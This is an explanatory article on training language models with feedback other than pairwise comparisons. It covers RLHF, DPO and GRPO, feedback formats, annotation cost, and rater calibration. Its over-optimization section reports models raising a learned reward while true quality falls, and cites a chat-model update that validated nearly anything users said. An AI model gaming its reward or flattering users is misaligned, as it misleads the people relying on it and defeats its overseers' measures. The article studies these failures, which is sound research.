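# Training AI on feedback other than pairwise comparisons: ratings, written critiques, corrections and AI-generated judgments

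## How models learn from comparisons, and the other forms feedback can take

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This gives it fluency and a good deal of knowledge, but the training does not favor true answers over misleading ones, or summaries that cover the main point over ones that miss it. Developers therefore add a later stage of training based on judgments of the model's own outputs. Most often the judgment is a pairwise comparison, in which a person reads two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. The usual procedure for learning from these choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, an influential 2022 model.

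A person can also score an output, comment on its faults, rewrite it or mark the phrase that is wrong, and an AI model can do any of these in the person's place. Knowing how training on comparisons works, and how much of a judge's opinion it leaves out, helps explain what these alternatives add.

### The RLHF pipeline

Researchers call the model in training the policy, because it amounts to a rule that gives every possible output a probability. Before RLHF begins, the policy has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning, which means training on good answers that people wrote. The procedure that Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, then runs as follows:

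1. The policy writes two or more outputs for each of many prompts.
2. People compare the outputs and record which they prefer.
3. Developers fit a reward model to these choices. This is a second model, which reads a prompt and an output and returns a number, higher for outputs that people would like better.
4. The policy writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable.

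The third step rests on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every output has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of a person preferring one output to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability, and turns zero into one half. If A has a reward of 1.2 and B a reward of 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and people should choose A about 69% of the time. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69%. Comparisons therefore determine only the differences between rewards, so a reward model can rank two summaries without indicating whether either is good enough to use.

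To build the reward model, developers typically take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer with one that produces a single number. They then train it to assign the highest possible probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each comparison is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). In the example, the penalty is 0.37 if the person chose A and 1.17 if the person chose B, so a choice to which the model assigned a low probability changes it more.

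The reward model was trained only on outputs like those in the comparisons, so if the policy's outputs become very different during the fourth step, they may score well without being good. To discourage this, developers subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Most early systems used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits the size of each update and uses an additional network to estimate the expected reward.

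### DPO and GRPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the known best solution to reward maximization with a KL penalty. That solution multiplies the starting model's probability for each output by e^(r/τ) and rescales the results, where r is the reward and τ is the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives τ · log(policy probability / starting probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula because both outputs answer the same prompt, leaving a loss that depends only on the policy, the starting model and the recorded choices. Each update raises the probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the other, and the change is larger when the policy currently has the pair in the wrong order. DPO needs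 no fresh outputs during training, but it still assumes that one hidden number per output explains people's choices.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which keeps the reinforcement learning but drops PPO's extra network, typically about as large as the policy itself. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of outputs (64 in the DeepSeekMath training run), and each output receives a score. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For example, scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0 become +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the update makes the first two outputs more probable and the other two less probable. The score can be any number, whether it comes from a reward model fitted to comparisons, a rating, or a program that checks the answer to a math problem, so GRPO is well suited to feedback other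 than comparisons.

### Over-optimization

However carefully developers fit it, a reward model only approximates what people value. Over-optimization is the point in training after which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for 100,000 pairs of outputs. As they optimized against one of these smaller models, the score from the large model first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve followed d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. Larger reward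 models and more comparisons gave better results, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. In this setup, the KL penalty only had the effect of stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Over-optimization differs from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples. Lambert explains in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that in over-optimization the policy really does get better at earning the score, but the score was never quite the right measure. DPO is also prone to over-optimization, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to DPO-type methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. In a case from practice,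 OpenAI released an update in April 2025 to GPT-4o, one of its chat models, that led it to validate nearly anything a user said. The company withdrew the update after three days. Lambert notes in *Lecture 9* of the course that accompanies his book that the training run had looked healthy on OpenAI's metrics.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. The attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. The formula fitted closely in tests with up to 300,000 comparisons. It implies that K should grow only with the logarithm of M, and that additional comparisons bring steeply diminishing returns. When the number of comparisons is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising M to its fourth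 power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

This is only partly an argument for richer feedback. The ceiling in the proof is the reward of the best output in the comparisons, and exact scores for those same outputs would not raise it. Written comments might help by giving reasons that also apply to outputs nobody has judged, but the theory excludes this possibility by assuming that the rewards of different outputs are unrelated.

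### What a comparison leaves out

A model writes two summaries of an invented news item: "The city council voted 7 to 4 on Tuesday to close the Elm Street bridge for repairs until March. Buses will take a detour."

- Summary A: "The council voted unanimously on Tuesday to close the Elm Street bridge until March."
- Summary B: "The council voted 7 to 4 to close the Elm Street bridge for repairs until March, and buses will take a detour."

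A judge's preference for B carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss, and less if B was likely to win. From this label alone, the reward model cannot learn whether B is slightly or vastly better, whether accuracy or coverage decided the choice, which word in A is false, or how to correct it. B is also longer, so the label supports "longer is better" and "get the vote right" equally well. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) connect this risk of rewarding the wrong feature to the small amount of information in each label in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

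Large numbers of comparisons make up for part of the loss. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the larger the gap in quality between two outputs, the more often people choose the better one, so a nearly even split should mean that the two are about equally good. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that this inference can fail when judges pay limited attention. In Xing's model, limited attention shrinks the true difference before it affects the choice. Suppose summary A is worse than summary B by 2 units of reward, but judges skim and register only a twentieth of the difference. They will pick B about 52% of the time, exactly as they would if the difference were 0.1 and they had examined it with full care. Xing calls the two situations "hard because hidden" and "hard because close", and proves that no one can tell them apart from the choices alone. At zero attention, a label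 is a coin toss and carries no information about quality, so more labels of the same kind do not help.

One number per output can represent people's choices only if A's lead over C (in log-odds) equals A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. Xing tested this on 15,001 votes between 32 models from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots. The rule failed to account for 4.2% of the variation, compared with the 2.5% expected from chance alone. The misfit is real but small, about 0.003 bits per comparison, and pooling votes from different people and prompts could cause it even if every voter paid attention. A single reward is therefore a decent approximation of average preferences. Differences hidden by the average are the more serious worry, and vote counts are not enough to determine how common they are.

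### One summary in six formats

The feedback format is the form in which a judge gives an opinion. *Bridging the Gap*, a 2023 survey by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, illustrates the main formats with short examples, and the council summary can be used in the same way. The ranking example also needs a summary C: "The council talked about a bridge."

| Format | Judgment of summary A | What stays open |
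|---|---|---|
| Ranking | B, then A, then C | How far apart they are, and why |
| Rating | 3 out of 5 | Which fault cost the points |
| Rating by attribute | Accuracy 2, coverage 3, fluency 5 | Where the inaccuracy is |
| Marked passage | "unanimously": major accuracy error | The missing detour, which has no words to mark |
| Critique | "The vote was 7 to 4, not unanimous, and the bus detour is missing." | How serious each fault is, and the exact repair |
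| Correction | "The council voted 7 to 4 on Tuesday to close the Elm Street bridge until March. Buses will take a detour." | Which of the changes mattered, and why |

A ranking of three outputs contains three pairwise comparisons but only about 2.6 bits of information, because the first two comparisons often determine the third. Longer rankings contain more information but tire the judge sooner. Ratings can show how much better one output is than another, and they allow comparison across prompts. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) reports that ratings are also noisier, because people interpret the same scale differently and drift toward its middle. Marking passages has a long history in translation, where professionals tag each error with its type and severity.

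Critiques and corrections both use language, but a correction gives the policy a text to imitate, which the judge has to be able to write. A critique such as "the bus detour is missing" is easier for the judge to write, but the training method must somehow turn it into a change in probabilities. Papers differ in how they use the word "critique". Kaufmann and colleagues use it for any direct verdict on a single piece of behavior, often just good or bad, whereas in work on language models it commonly means a written comment.

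Developers can convert almost any richer form of feedback into comparisons and use it in the standard pipeline, but the conversion discards the extra information. Two unequal ratings yield a comparison, and so does a correction, if one assumes that the judge prefers the new version to the old. Developers generally can't reverse the process; they can't recover a critique from a comparison, for example. Whether the extra information is worth the effort of collecting it depends on the task.

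### Source and granularity

Format is easy to confuse with the source of the feedback. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* separates the two and distinguishes four sources:

- people who give explicit judgments;
- users whose behavior hints at one, for instance by regenerating an answer or closing the tab;
- AI models;
- programs that check a result, such as a test suite for code.

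Each source can produce more than one format. A program that checks math answers gives a crude rating, pass or fail, but developers can also use its results to build comparisons by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one. A language model can produce every kind of feedback in the table, and much "AI feedback" consists of comparisons, so it isn't an alternative to them in the way that critiques are. The source mainly affects cost and reliability. Programs give consistent results but are useful only where they can check the work, and a score of 3 out of 5 may be more or less trustworthy depending on whether it comes from a professional editor, a hurried user or another model.

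Feedback also varies independently in granularity, meaning how much of the output is judged at once. It can apply to a whole output or to single steps, such as the lines of a mathematical argument or the individual actions of an AI agent. *DeepSeekMath* describes versions of GRPO for both. With one score per output, every word in the output receives the same value, including words in the sound steps of a solution that ends badly. With a score for each step, a word's value is the sum of the normalized scores from that point on, which ties credit and blame more closely to the steps responsible. Kaufmann and colleagues write that fine-grained feedback is much easier to learn from but tedious for people to give, while judging longer stretches lets people see the context but leaves the algorithm to work out which part led to the judgment.

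### Why comparisons became the default

Comparisons became the standard form of feedback mostly because choosing between two answers takes less skill and time than writing an ideal one. They also work for qualities such as tone or tact that have no single correct version. Relative judgments are easier than absolute ones, too. A judge who rates summaries one at a time has to apply the same standard to hundreds of them, while a judge who compares two summaries can measure each against the other. Kaufmann and colleagues cite evidence that comparing reduces bias and inconsistency, even when the judge is an AI model.

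The mathematics reinforced the habit of using pairs, since both the Bradley–Terry loss and DPO take pairs as input. Even when judges give more detail, developers tend to leave it out of training. In its early work on Claude models, for example, Anthropic collected preferences on an eight-point scale that recorded how much better one answer was. Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* that almost everyone reduces such judgments to "chosen" and "rejected" and keeps any ratings separately, and that developers seldom make extensive use of marked passages or written critiques, which are harder to collect.

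## Choosing a feedback format for a task

If the value of extra detail depends on the task, a developer who always collects the same kind of feedback wastes some effort. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* treats it as established that no single format is best across tasks, and cites one experiment as evidence. In *Diverse AI Feedback For Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Yu, Lin and colleagues trained the same model on critiques, corrections, comparisons and several mixtures of them. The best mixture clearly beat each format used alone. The reason is less clear, and comparisons did better in the detailed results than the headline result suggests.

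### Matching formats to uncertainty

Yu and colleagues call their method Diverse AI Feedback (DAIF). They took 30,000 problems from public datasets, 10,000 each for question answering, dialogue and summaries of Reddit posts. The policy was Vicuna-7B, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, supplied all the feedback. The method has five steps:

1. The policy answers each problem, always taking the most probable next word.
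2. The developers compute the perplexity of each answer, which is the inverse of the (geometric) average probability that the policy gave to the words in it. A perplexity of 1 means that the policy was certain of every word, and a perplexity of 4 means that it was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words.
3. They sort the problems by perplexity and cut the list into three equal groups.
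4. GPT-3.5 writes a critique for each problem in the low group, a correction for each in the middle group, and a comparison of two sampled answers for each in the high group.
5. The developers turn everything into pairs and train on them, either with DPO or with a reward model and PPO. A correction beats the original answer. For a critique, the policy first rewrites its own answer as the critique suggests, and the rewrite beats the original.

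The choice of formats in the fourth step came from a pilot study. For 500 other problems, Yu and colleagues collected all three kinds of feedback and calculated the information gain of each. Information gain is the expected reduction in uncertainty that a piece of feedback brings. Here the uncertainty is about which answer in a pair is better:

IG = H(p) − H(p*), where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

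In this formula, p is the policy's probability for the better answer divided by its total probability for both answers. The second term, p*, is the same fraction for the ideal policy that DPO starts from, which multiplies each original probability by e^(R/τ), where R is the reward and τ is the strength of the KL penalty. The rewards came from OpenAssist, an open reward model with 6.9 billion parameters.

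Suppose the policy assigns both answers equal probability, so p is 0.5 and H(p) is 1 bit. If the better answer's reward is higher by 2τ, p* is 0.88, H(p*) is 0.53 bits and the gain is 0.47 bits. By this measure, critiques did slightly better in the low group, corrections in the middle group and comparisons in the high group.

A weakness of the formula is that it measures how sure the policy is but not whether it is right. If the policy gives the better answer a probability of only 12% and the same reward difference raises this to 50%, uncertainty rises and the "gain" is −0.47 bits. Yet the feedback has corrected a confident mistake, which is arguably the most useful thing feedback can do.

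Yu and colleagues also explain this more intuitively with an example from each group. On an easy question about the War of 1812, the policy improved its own answer after a critique, and its rewrite scored higher than GPT-3.5's (0.68 against 0.52). On a harder question about feelings of inferiority, GPT-3.5's correction scored well above the policy's rewrite (2.72 against 1.75). On the hardest example, a summary, a second sampled answer scored higher than either rewrite. Critiques therefore seem to work as long as the policy can act on them, and sampling becomes more useful when the policy's answers vary more in quality.

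### Results by task

The table gives the average OpenAssist reward on 3,000 new prompts, 1,000 for each task. The first four columns of scores are for DPO.

| Training feedback | Summaries | Dialogue | Questions | DPO average | PPO average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critiques only | 0.627 | 0.633 | 0.806 | 0.689 | 0.683 |
| Corrections only | 0.562 | 0.590 | 0.930 | 0.694 | 0.708 |
| Comparisons only | 1.013 | 0.608 | 0.772 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
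| A random format for each problem | 0.708 | 0.613 | 0.850 | 0.724 | 0.695 |
| All three on every problem | 0.582 | 0.587 | 0.843 | 0.671 | 0.662 |
| Matched by uncertainty | 1.186 | 0.852 | 0.993 | 1.010 | 0.836 |

The policy scored 0.456 before this training. Matching by uncertainty gave the best average under both algorithms. Using a variety of formats did not help by itself. A random mix did worse than comparisons alone, and collecting all three formats for every problem gave the lowest average, despite using three times as much feedback.

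OpenAssist is not an independent evaluator here, since the same reward model had helped to select the formats. But the matched models also did better in the other evaluations, so the improvement is real for this policy and these tasks. On a scale of 1 to 5, GPT-4 gave the matched DPO model 4.16 and the comparison-only model 3.78. Six language researchers also compared the models' answers on 300 test examples. The matched DPO model won 51.4% of the time against the comparison-only model and lost 19.1%, with the rest tied. Under PPO, the matched model won 33.8% and lost 17.9%.

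### Task, uncertainty or training method

With DPO, comparisons were the best format for summaries, critiques for dialogue and corrections for questions. The lead in dialogue was small, though, and GPT-4's grades there were almost equal (3.54 for critiques and 3.52 for comparisons). With PPO, comparisons were best for summaries and dialogue and only 0.002 behind corrections for questions. The best format therefore depended on the task with DPO, but a developer using PPO could have used comparisons for all three tasks with almost no loss.

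Yu and colleagues argue that choosing a feedback format by uncertainty works better than choosing it by task. When they gave every dialogue problem a critique, every question a correction and every summary a comparison, the DPO average was 0.872, compared with 1.010 when they chose by uncertainty. But about 72% of all problems received the same format either way, and 9,198 of the 10,000 problems in the high-perplexity group were summaries. Choosing by uncertainty raised the score on summaries from 0.968 to 1.186, even though 92% of them had comparisons in both versions. Either the problems whose format changed had a large effect or part of the difference is noise, and the published scores have no error bars.

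In a third version, Yu and colleagues ranked problems by perplexity within each task, so that a third of the summaries received critiques, a third corrections and a third comparisons. The score for summaries fell to 0.738, far below the 1.013 from comparisons alone. Being easier than other summaries was evidently not enough to make critiques or corrections work. This result fits the view that summaries need comparisons. It also fits the view that only absolute perplexity matters, because even the easier summaries had high perplexity compared with the whole set of problems.

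The order of the formats also mattered. Across the six ways of assigning three formats to three groups of problems, DPO averages ranged from 0.665 to 1.010, with the proposed order scoring highest. The second-best order, at 0.890, used comparisons for the easiest problems and corrections for the hardest. The information-gain account does not predict that result, because under it comparisons are most useful where the policy is most uncertain.

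Because every piece of feedback became a pair before training, the experiment mainly compares three ways of producing pairs. A critique affected the policy only through a rewritten answer, so the policy was not trained on the critique's reasons. The pairs also differed in who wrote the better answer, which was GPT-3.5 for corrections and Vicuna for the other two formats. The cutoffs probably depend on the models as well, since a policy much better than Vicuna-7B at revising its own work should benefit from critiques on harder problems. Developers can therefore reuse the pilot study more than the particular thirds it produced.

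### The case for comparisons

Richer feedback may add little if the goal is only to predict which output most people prefer. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* tests this on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several people compare the same two responses, score how much better one is and explain why. The analysis estimates mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A simple classifier predicts the majority's verdict from one annotator's choice, then from the choice and the score, and then from the choice, the score and a numerical encoding of the written reasons. The improvement at each stage is the information that the new item adds. The choice supplied most of the information, and the scores and reasons added only a little.

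Using the majority vote as the target favors this result, because each annotator's choice is one of the votes counted. Even if three people voted by tossing coins, each would match the majority 75% of the time. The classifier is also simple and works from a fixed, compressed encoding of the text, so it may miss information that a language model could use. The analysis shows that one vote predicts a vote count well, which is a weaker finding than that reasons are of little use in training.

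Critiques did better at predicting how strongly an annotator preferred one response. The written reasons provided 0.89 bits of information about the size of the score beyond what the choice itself provided, and essentially none after shuffling the reasons among annotators. Within each of the four domains (code, general, multilingual and science), they provided between 0.72 and 0.86 bits. This advantage also comes partly from collecting reasons and scores together, since a comment may simply repeat that one response is "much better". The comments also gave weak information about the direction of improvement. Differences between the comments on two responses corresponded to differences between the responses themselves, most clearly for code and least clearly for multilingual prompts.

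Results from actual reward models are similar. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues collected ratings, comparisons and written justifications for the same prompts and responses, so that the formats could be compared fairly. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the right response, a model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0. Models trained from scratch on comparisons scored 91.5, or 92.7 with extra weight on strong preferences. Training a model to write out the justification before giving its verdict made its judgments worse. It scored 88.1, compared with 90.0 for the same kind of model trained on the verdict alone.

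A more abstract argument for comparisons comes from machine teaching, which studies how a teacher who already knows the goal should choose examples for a learner. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) consider agents that move through small grid worlds. The reward for a route is w · Φ, where Φ lists the route's known features, such as contact with lava, and w holds their weights, which the learner doesn't know. If route A is better than route B, then w · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) ≥ 0. The learner can rule out every set of weights that violates this inequality, and it knows more about the reward as fewer possibilities remain.

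Larian and colleagues prove that, with unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow the possible rewards to a strictly smaller set than demonstrations of the best route, corrections of the agent's route, or emergency stops do. In the proofs, a correction amounts to a comparison between the new route and the old one, and a demonstration amounts to many comparisons between the best route and the others. Comparisons can therefore convey everything the alternatives can, and they can also rank two bad routes, which a demonstration never does.

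The result assumes that the reward is an exact weighted sum of known features and that the teacher never makes a mistake. An error-free teacher corresponds to an infinite value of the rationality parameter beta, which measures how reliably feedback follows what a person values. The result also assumes that there is at least one comparison whose outcome does not already follow from the other feedback. The proofs do not cover written critiques.

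Comparisons have an advantage over corrections because they can involve routes with different starting points, while a correction always keeps the original start. For a language model, the starting point is the prompt, and judges in RLHF normally compare two outputs for the same prompt. Under that restriction, unlimited comparisons and unlimited corrections would give exactly the same constraints. Comparisons would still have an advantage over demonstrations, since judges can rank two poor answers.

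The ranking of formats changes when there is little feedback. Larian and colleagues gave 1 to 20 pieces of feedback in one grid world and measured the set of rewards still consistent with it. Demonstrations left the smallest set at every amount of feedback, because each one rules out many alternatives, and comparisons came close only after about 15. Choosing good questions mattered even more than the format. When the teacher picked the most informative environments and questions, the learned rewards worked almost perfectly in new grid worlds with nearly every format. With random questions, emergency stops worked better than comparisons in the lava world, because people stop an agent just before it reaches lava, while two random routes rarely differ in whether they touch it.

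### What the model has to learn

Developers can start choosing a format by considering what kind of mistake they want training to remove. If outputs are acceptable but people want them to be better overall, comparisons show which direction to improve in. If the aim is to find the wrong step in a long argument, or to stop a summarizer from making up unanimous votes, feedback that points to the specific error is more direct.

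Comparisons are also weak when a developer must choose between improvements on different prompts. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no training method that uses only data on which response is better can always find the best model. Suppose one model corrects a dangerous medical error and another fixes the spelling in an unrelated answer. Each improvement wins one comparison. A developer who cares more about medicine and one who cares more about spelling would record identical data, so no algorithm could satisfy both. Comparing responses to the same prompt doesn't show how much an improvement on that prompt matters relative to an improvement on another.

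They propose asking how much a person would pay to replace one response with the other, and training on that amount. In 401 small tests, where two models differed on only three prompts, this method picked the person's preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for DPO. In full-scale training on 25,000 such judgments, the new method and DPO chose the better response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When the test gave more weight to responses people would pay more for, the gap widened, with the new method scoring 56.7% and DPO 52.8%. Training on the amounts therefore changed which mistakes the model fixed more than how many it fixed. The new method did worse on purely stylistic differences.

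The goal may also be to predict one person's taste instead of an average. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could predict the judgments of 32 trained annotators from examples of their earlier choices. The best version was up to 9.9 percentage points more accurate than a model with no information about the annotator, and the annotators' spoken explanations helped most. Records of their clicks and reading behavior were easier to collect but often made the predictions worse. Explanations seem to help more here than in the HelpSteer3 analysis because they contain personal reasons, which are lost in a majority verdict.

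### Who can judge, and who can use the judgment

Judges need different abilities for each format. To compare outputs, a judge only has to recognize the better one, but even this can be hard when outputs are long. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues gave annotators source documents, difficult questions and two long answers. Agreement on the better answer was only 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many judges can't provide corrections once the policy writes better than they do, and even to write a critique, a judge has to find the fault.

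The choice of format also depends on what the policy can do. The policy learns little from a comparison if both outputs contain the same error. For example, if two council summaries both wrongly report a unanimous vote, the judge can't reward the right one. A critique used for rewriting needs a policy that can carry out the advice, as in the War of 1812 example. Developers can check these conditions before collecting much data by gathering every format under consideration on a few hundred problems and seeing how often each produces an output that is clearly better than the original. This is close to the pilot study by Yu and colleagues, but people or a program should decide which outputs are better, so that the choice does not depend on a single reward model.

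### Comparing formats at equal cost

Most experiments compare feedback formats using equal numbers of examples. Yu and colleagues gave each problem one piece of feedback in most of their conditions, and *MAVRL* (2026), a simulation that merges several formats, budgets by the number of samples of each. Equal counts are fair only if the formats cost the same, and for human judges they often do not. The annotators in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) took an average of 61.5 seconds to compare two summaries, 182.5 seconds to write a critique and 195.5 seconds to write an ideal summary. At those rates, a hundred hours of work would produce about 5,850 comparisons, 1,970 critiques or 1,840 ideal summaries. A test with 2,000 of each would spend about three times as much money on each written format as on comparisons.

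Detailed feedback adds proportionally less time when the material takes long to read. CH-Wang and colleagues found that choosing between two long answers took 419 seconds, while marking the good and bad passages in both, with reasons, and then choosing took 455 seconds, or 9% more. Annotators told Whitfill and Slocum that naming an amount to show how strongly they preferred an answer added roughly 6% to 10% to their time, though nobody measured it. For work in several turns, *MINT* (2023), a test of language models that use tools and receive feedback, puts one written comment at 96 seconds, or about $90 per hundred comments at the average US private-sector wage.

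Getting usable feedback takes more work than making a single judgment. Wang and colleagues asked three to five people for each comparison, dropped 10% of the tasks because the answers were too far apart, and excluded another 22% of samples because no clear preference emerged. Each usable comparison therefore took several times as much work as a single judgment. Critiques and corrections also need checking, and critiques require additional computing time for the rewrite.

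The study by CH-Wang and colleagues comes close to a test at equal cost. After annotators marked the passages, the policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, rewrote the disliked ones one at a time. Each new version was paired with the previous one and treated as the better of the two. In human evaluations, the resulting model had an Elo score of 1634, against 1465 for a model trained on ordinary comparisons, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 73% of the time. Spending the additional 9% on more comparisons would have added only about 24 pairs to the 277 available, which is very unlikely to have closed the gap. The extra pairs from the step-by-step rewrites explain little of the result, since a model trained on a reduced sample of them still reached 1620. However, the evaluation was small, with 40 prompts and 263 judgments, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from 4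 to 247 points.

A fair test also needs more than one budget. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, divided budgets of up to 20,000 examples between demonstrations, meaning complete model answers, and comparisons. Below about 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. Above that, the best results usually came from mixing the two, with a larger share of comparisons as the budget grew. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with one quarter demonstrations matched 20,000 examples with three quarters demonstrations. Comparisons alone did poorly on math because the policy had not yet learned to write out its reasoning, and spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations fixed this. The general pattern held for most of the price ratios they tried, from demonstrations costing ten times as much as comparisons to a fifth as much. The grid worlds showed a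 similar change with budget, but for different reasons.

The price difference between critiques and comparisons also matters less than it seems when the budget is large. If the attainable gain from M comparisons grows with the square root of log M, as Aouad and colleagues derived, then going from 2,000 to 6,000 comparisons raises it by only about 7%. A critique that costs three times as much as a comparison can therefore be worth buying even if it is less than three times as useful.

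Such a test should use well-chosen pairs, since random pairs waste much of the judges' time. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated judges who ranked 100 items with hidden values. Their method runs in rounds, like a chess tournament, and pairs the items whose results are hardest to predict. It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while the standard approach, with random pairs and a Bradley–Terry model, needed more than 17,500 to do better. The simulation did not train a language model, and the saving may be smaller when prompts differ and judges tire. Still, if a new format beats random comparisons at equal cost, the reason may be the poor choice of pairs rather than the format.

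A developer could fix a budget in hours or dollars, collect as much feedback in each format as it allows, and train the same starting model on each format with the method that suits it best. Repeating this at two or three budgets would show whether the formats keep the same ranking, and repeated training runs would show how much of the difference between them is noise. The final judges should not have supplied or selected any of the feedback. The human evaluation by Yu and colleagues met this condition, but the OpenAssist scores in their main results did not.

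## Collecting and training on ratings, thumbs and marked passages

Yu and colleagues turned every judgment into a pair before training, but ratings, thumbs and marked passages each have a training method that uses them directly. Judges can give all three quickly because they don't have to write anything, but each kind of feedback can go wrong in a different way.

### Ratings and squared error

Training on scores is older than training on comparisons. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, trace it to the 2000s, when researchers built agents that learned from numerical rewards given by people. One of these agents operated on a social network and adjusted its behavior based on the rewards users gave it.

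A judge reads a language model's output and gives it a score, for example from 0 to 4. Developers then fit a reward model to these scores by regression. The reward model can have the same design as one trained on comparisons, but the penalty is the squared error, (predicted score − given score)². If the judge gave a summary a 3, the penalty is 0.64 for a prediction of 2.2 and 4 for a prediction of 1.

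A model trained with squared error to predict ratings gives scores on the raters' scale, so a 3 means the same thing for every prompt, and developers can discard all training examples that score below 3. They can't do this with a Bradley–Terry model because it learns from comparisons, which determine only the differences between rewards. The best Bradley–Terry model in the HelpSteer2-Preference study by Wang and colleagues gave rewards with no fixed meaning, ranging from −33.5 to 2.65.

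*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-documented public ratings. About 1,000 people in the United States scored two responses to each of 10,681 prompts for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people scored each response, and two more scored it if the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness. The reward model predicts all five scores at once. Predicting verbosity separately should help separate length from quality.

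Agreement on helpfulness, corrected for chance, rose from 0.465 to 0.791 after the team clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable raters, kept only the three closest scores for each response and dropped about 10% of the samples. The dataset excludes around half of all annotations. Removing outliers automatically raises agreement, so the final figure overstates how much two new raters would agree. Agreement on coherence reached only 0.428, probably because scores averaged 3.64 out of 4, which left little variation.

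Some of the attributes also overlap. Correctness and helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.94, so collecting both added little information, whereas verbosity was almost unrelated to helpfulness (0.06).

The effort seems to have helped. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters scored 88.8 on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2, and 66.1 after training on its predecessor, which had one rater per response. According to *HelpSteer* (2023), even those earlier raters worked from written criteria for every level of the scale, took a training course and passed a test with 35 sample responses. The prompts and responses also changed between the two datasets, so better ratings explain only part of the improvement.

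### Raters with different scales

Squared error treats a 4 from one person as equal to a 4 from anyone else. Suppose a lenient rater and a strict rater both score the three summaries of the council's bridge vote:

| | Summary A | Summary B | Summary C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Strict rater | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Either rater, centered | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The raters agree about which summary is better and by how much. But in large datasets, it is rare for every rater to score every output. If the training data contains only the lenient score for A and the strict score for B, the reward model learns to rank A (4) above B (3), even though both raters think B is better. Centering, which means subtracting each rater's average, changes A's score to 0 and B's to +1. Adding back the overall average of 3 returns the scores to the original scale. If one rater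 also spreads scores more widely than the other, developers can divide each rater's centered scores by that rater's standard deviation.

Centering works only if the raters see outputs of similar quality on average. If the strict rater received worse summaries, subtracting the average erases a real difference in quality, so developers should assign outputs at random. Each rater also needs to score enough outputs for the average to be reliable. With a standard deviation of 1.27, as for helpfulness in HelpSteer2, an average over 10 ratings is typically off by about 0.4 points, and an average over 100 by about 0.13. Centering also can't resolve differences in what raters value, such as one caring about accuracy and another about brevity.

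### When ratings and comparisons disagree

People may judge the same outputs differently when they rate them than when they compare them, even with well-matched scales. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested this with responses from Alpaca-7B, a small open chat model. Annotators scored single responses from 1 to 7. Separately, annotators compared pairs of the same responses and could call them equal. The researchers then converted the ratings into comparisons and checked whether these matched the direct comparisons, for 500 pairs judged by people and 42,000 judged by GPT-3.5.

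| Ratings and comparisons | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
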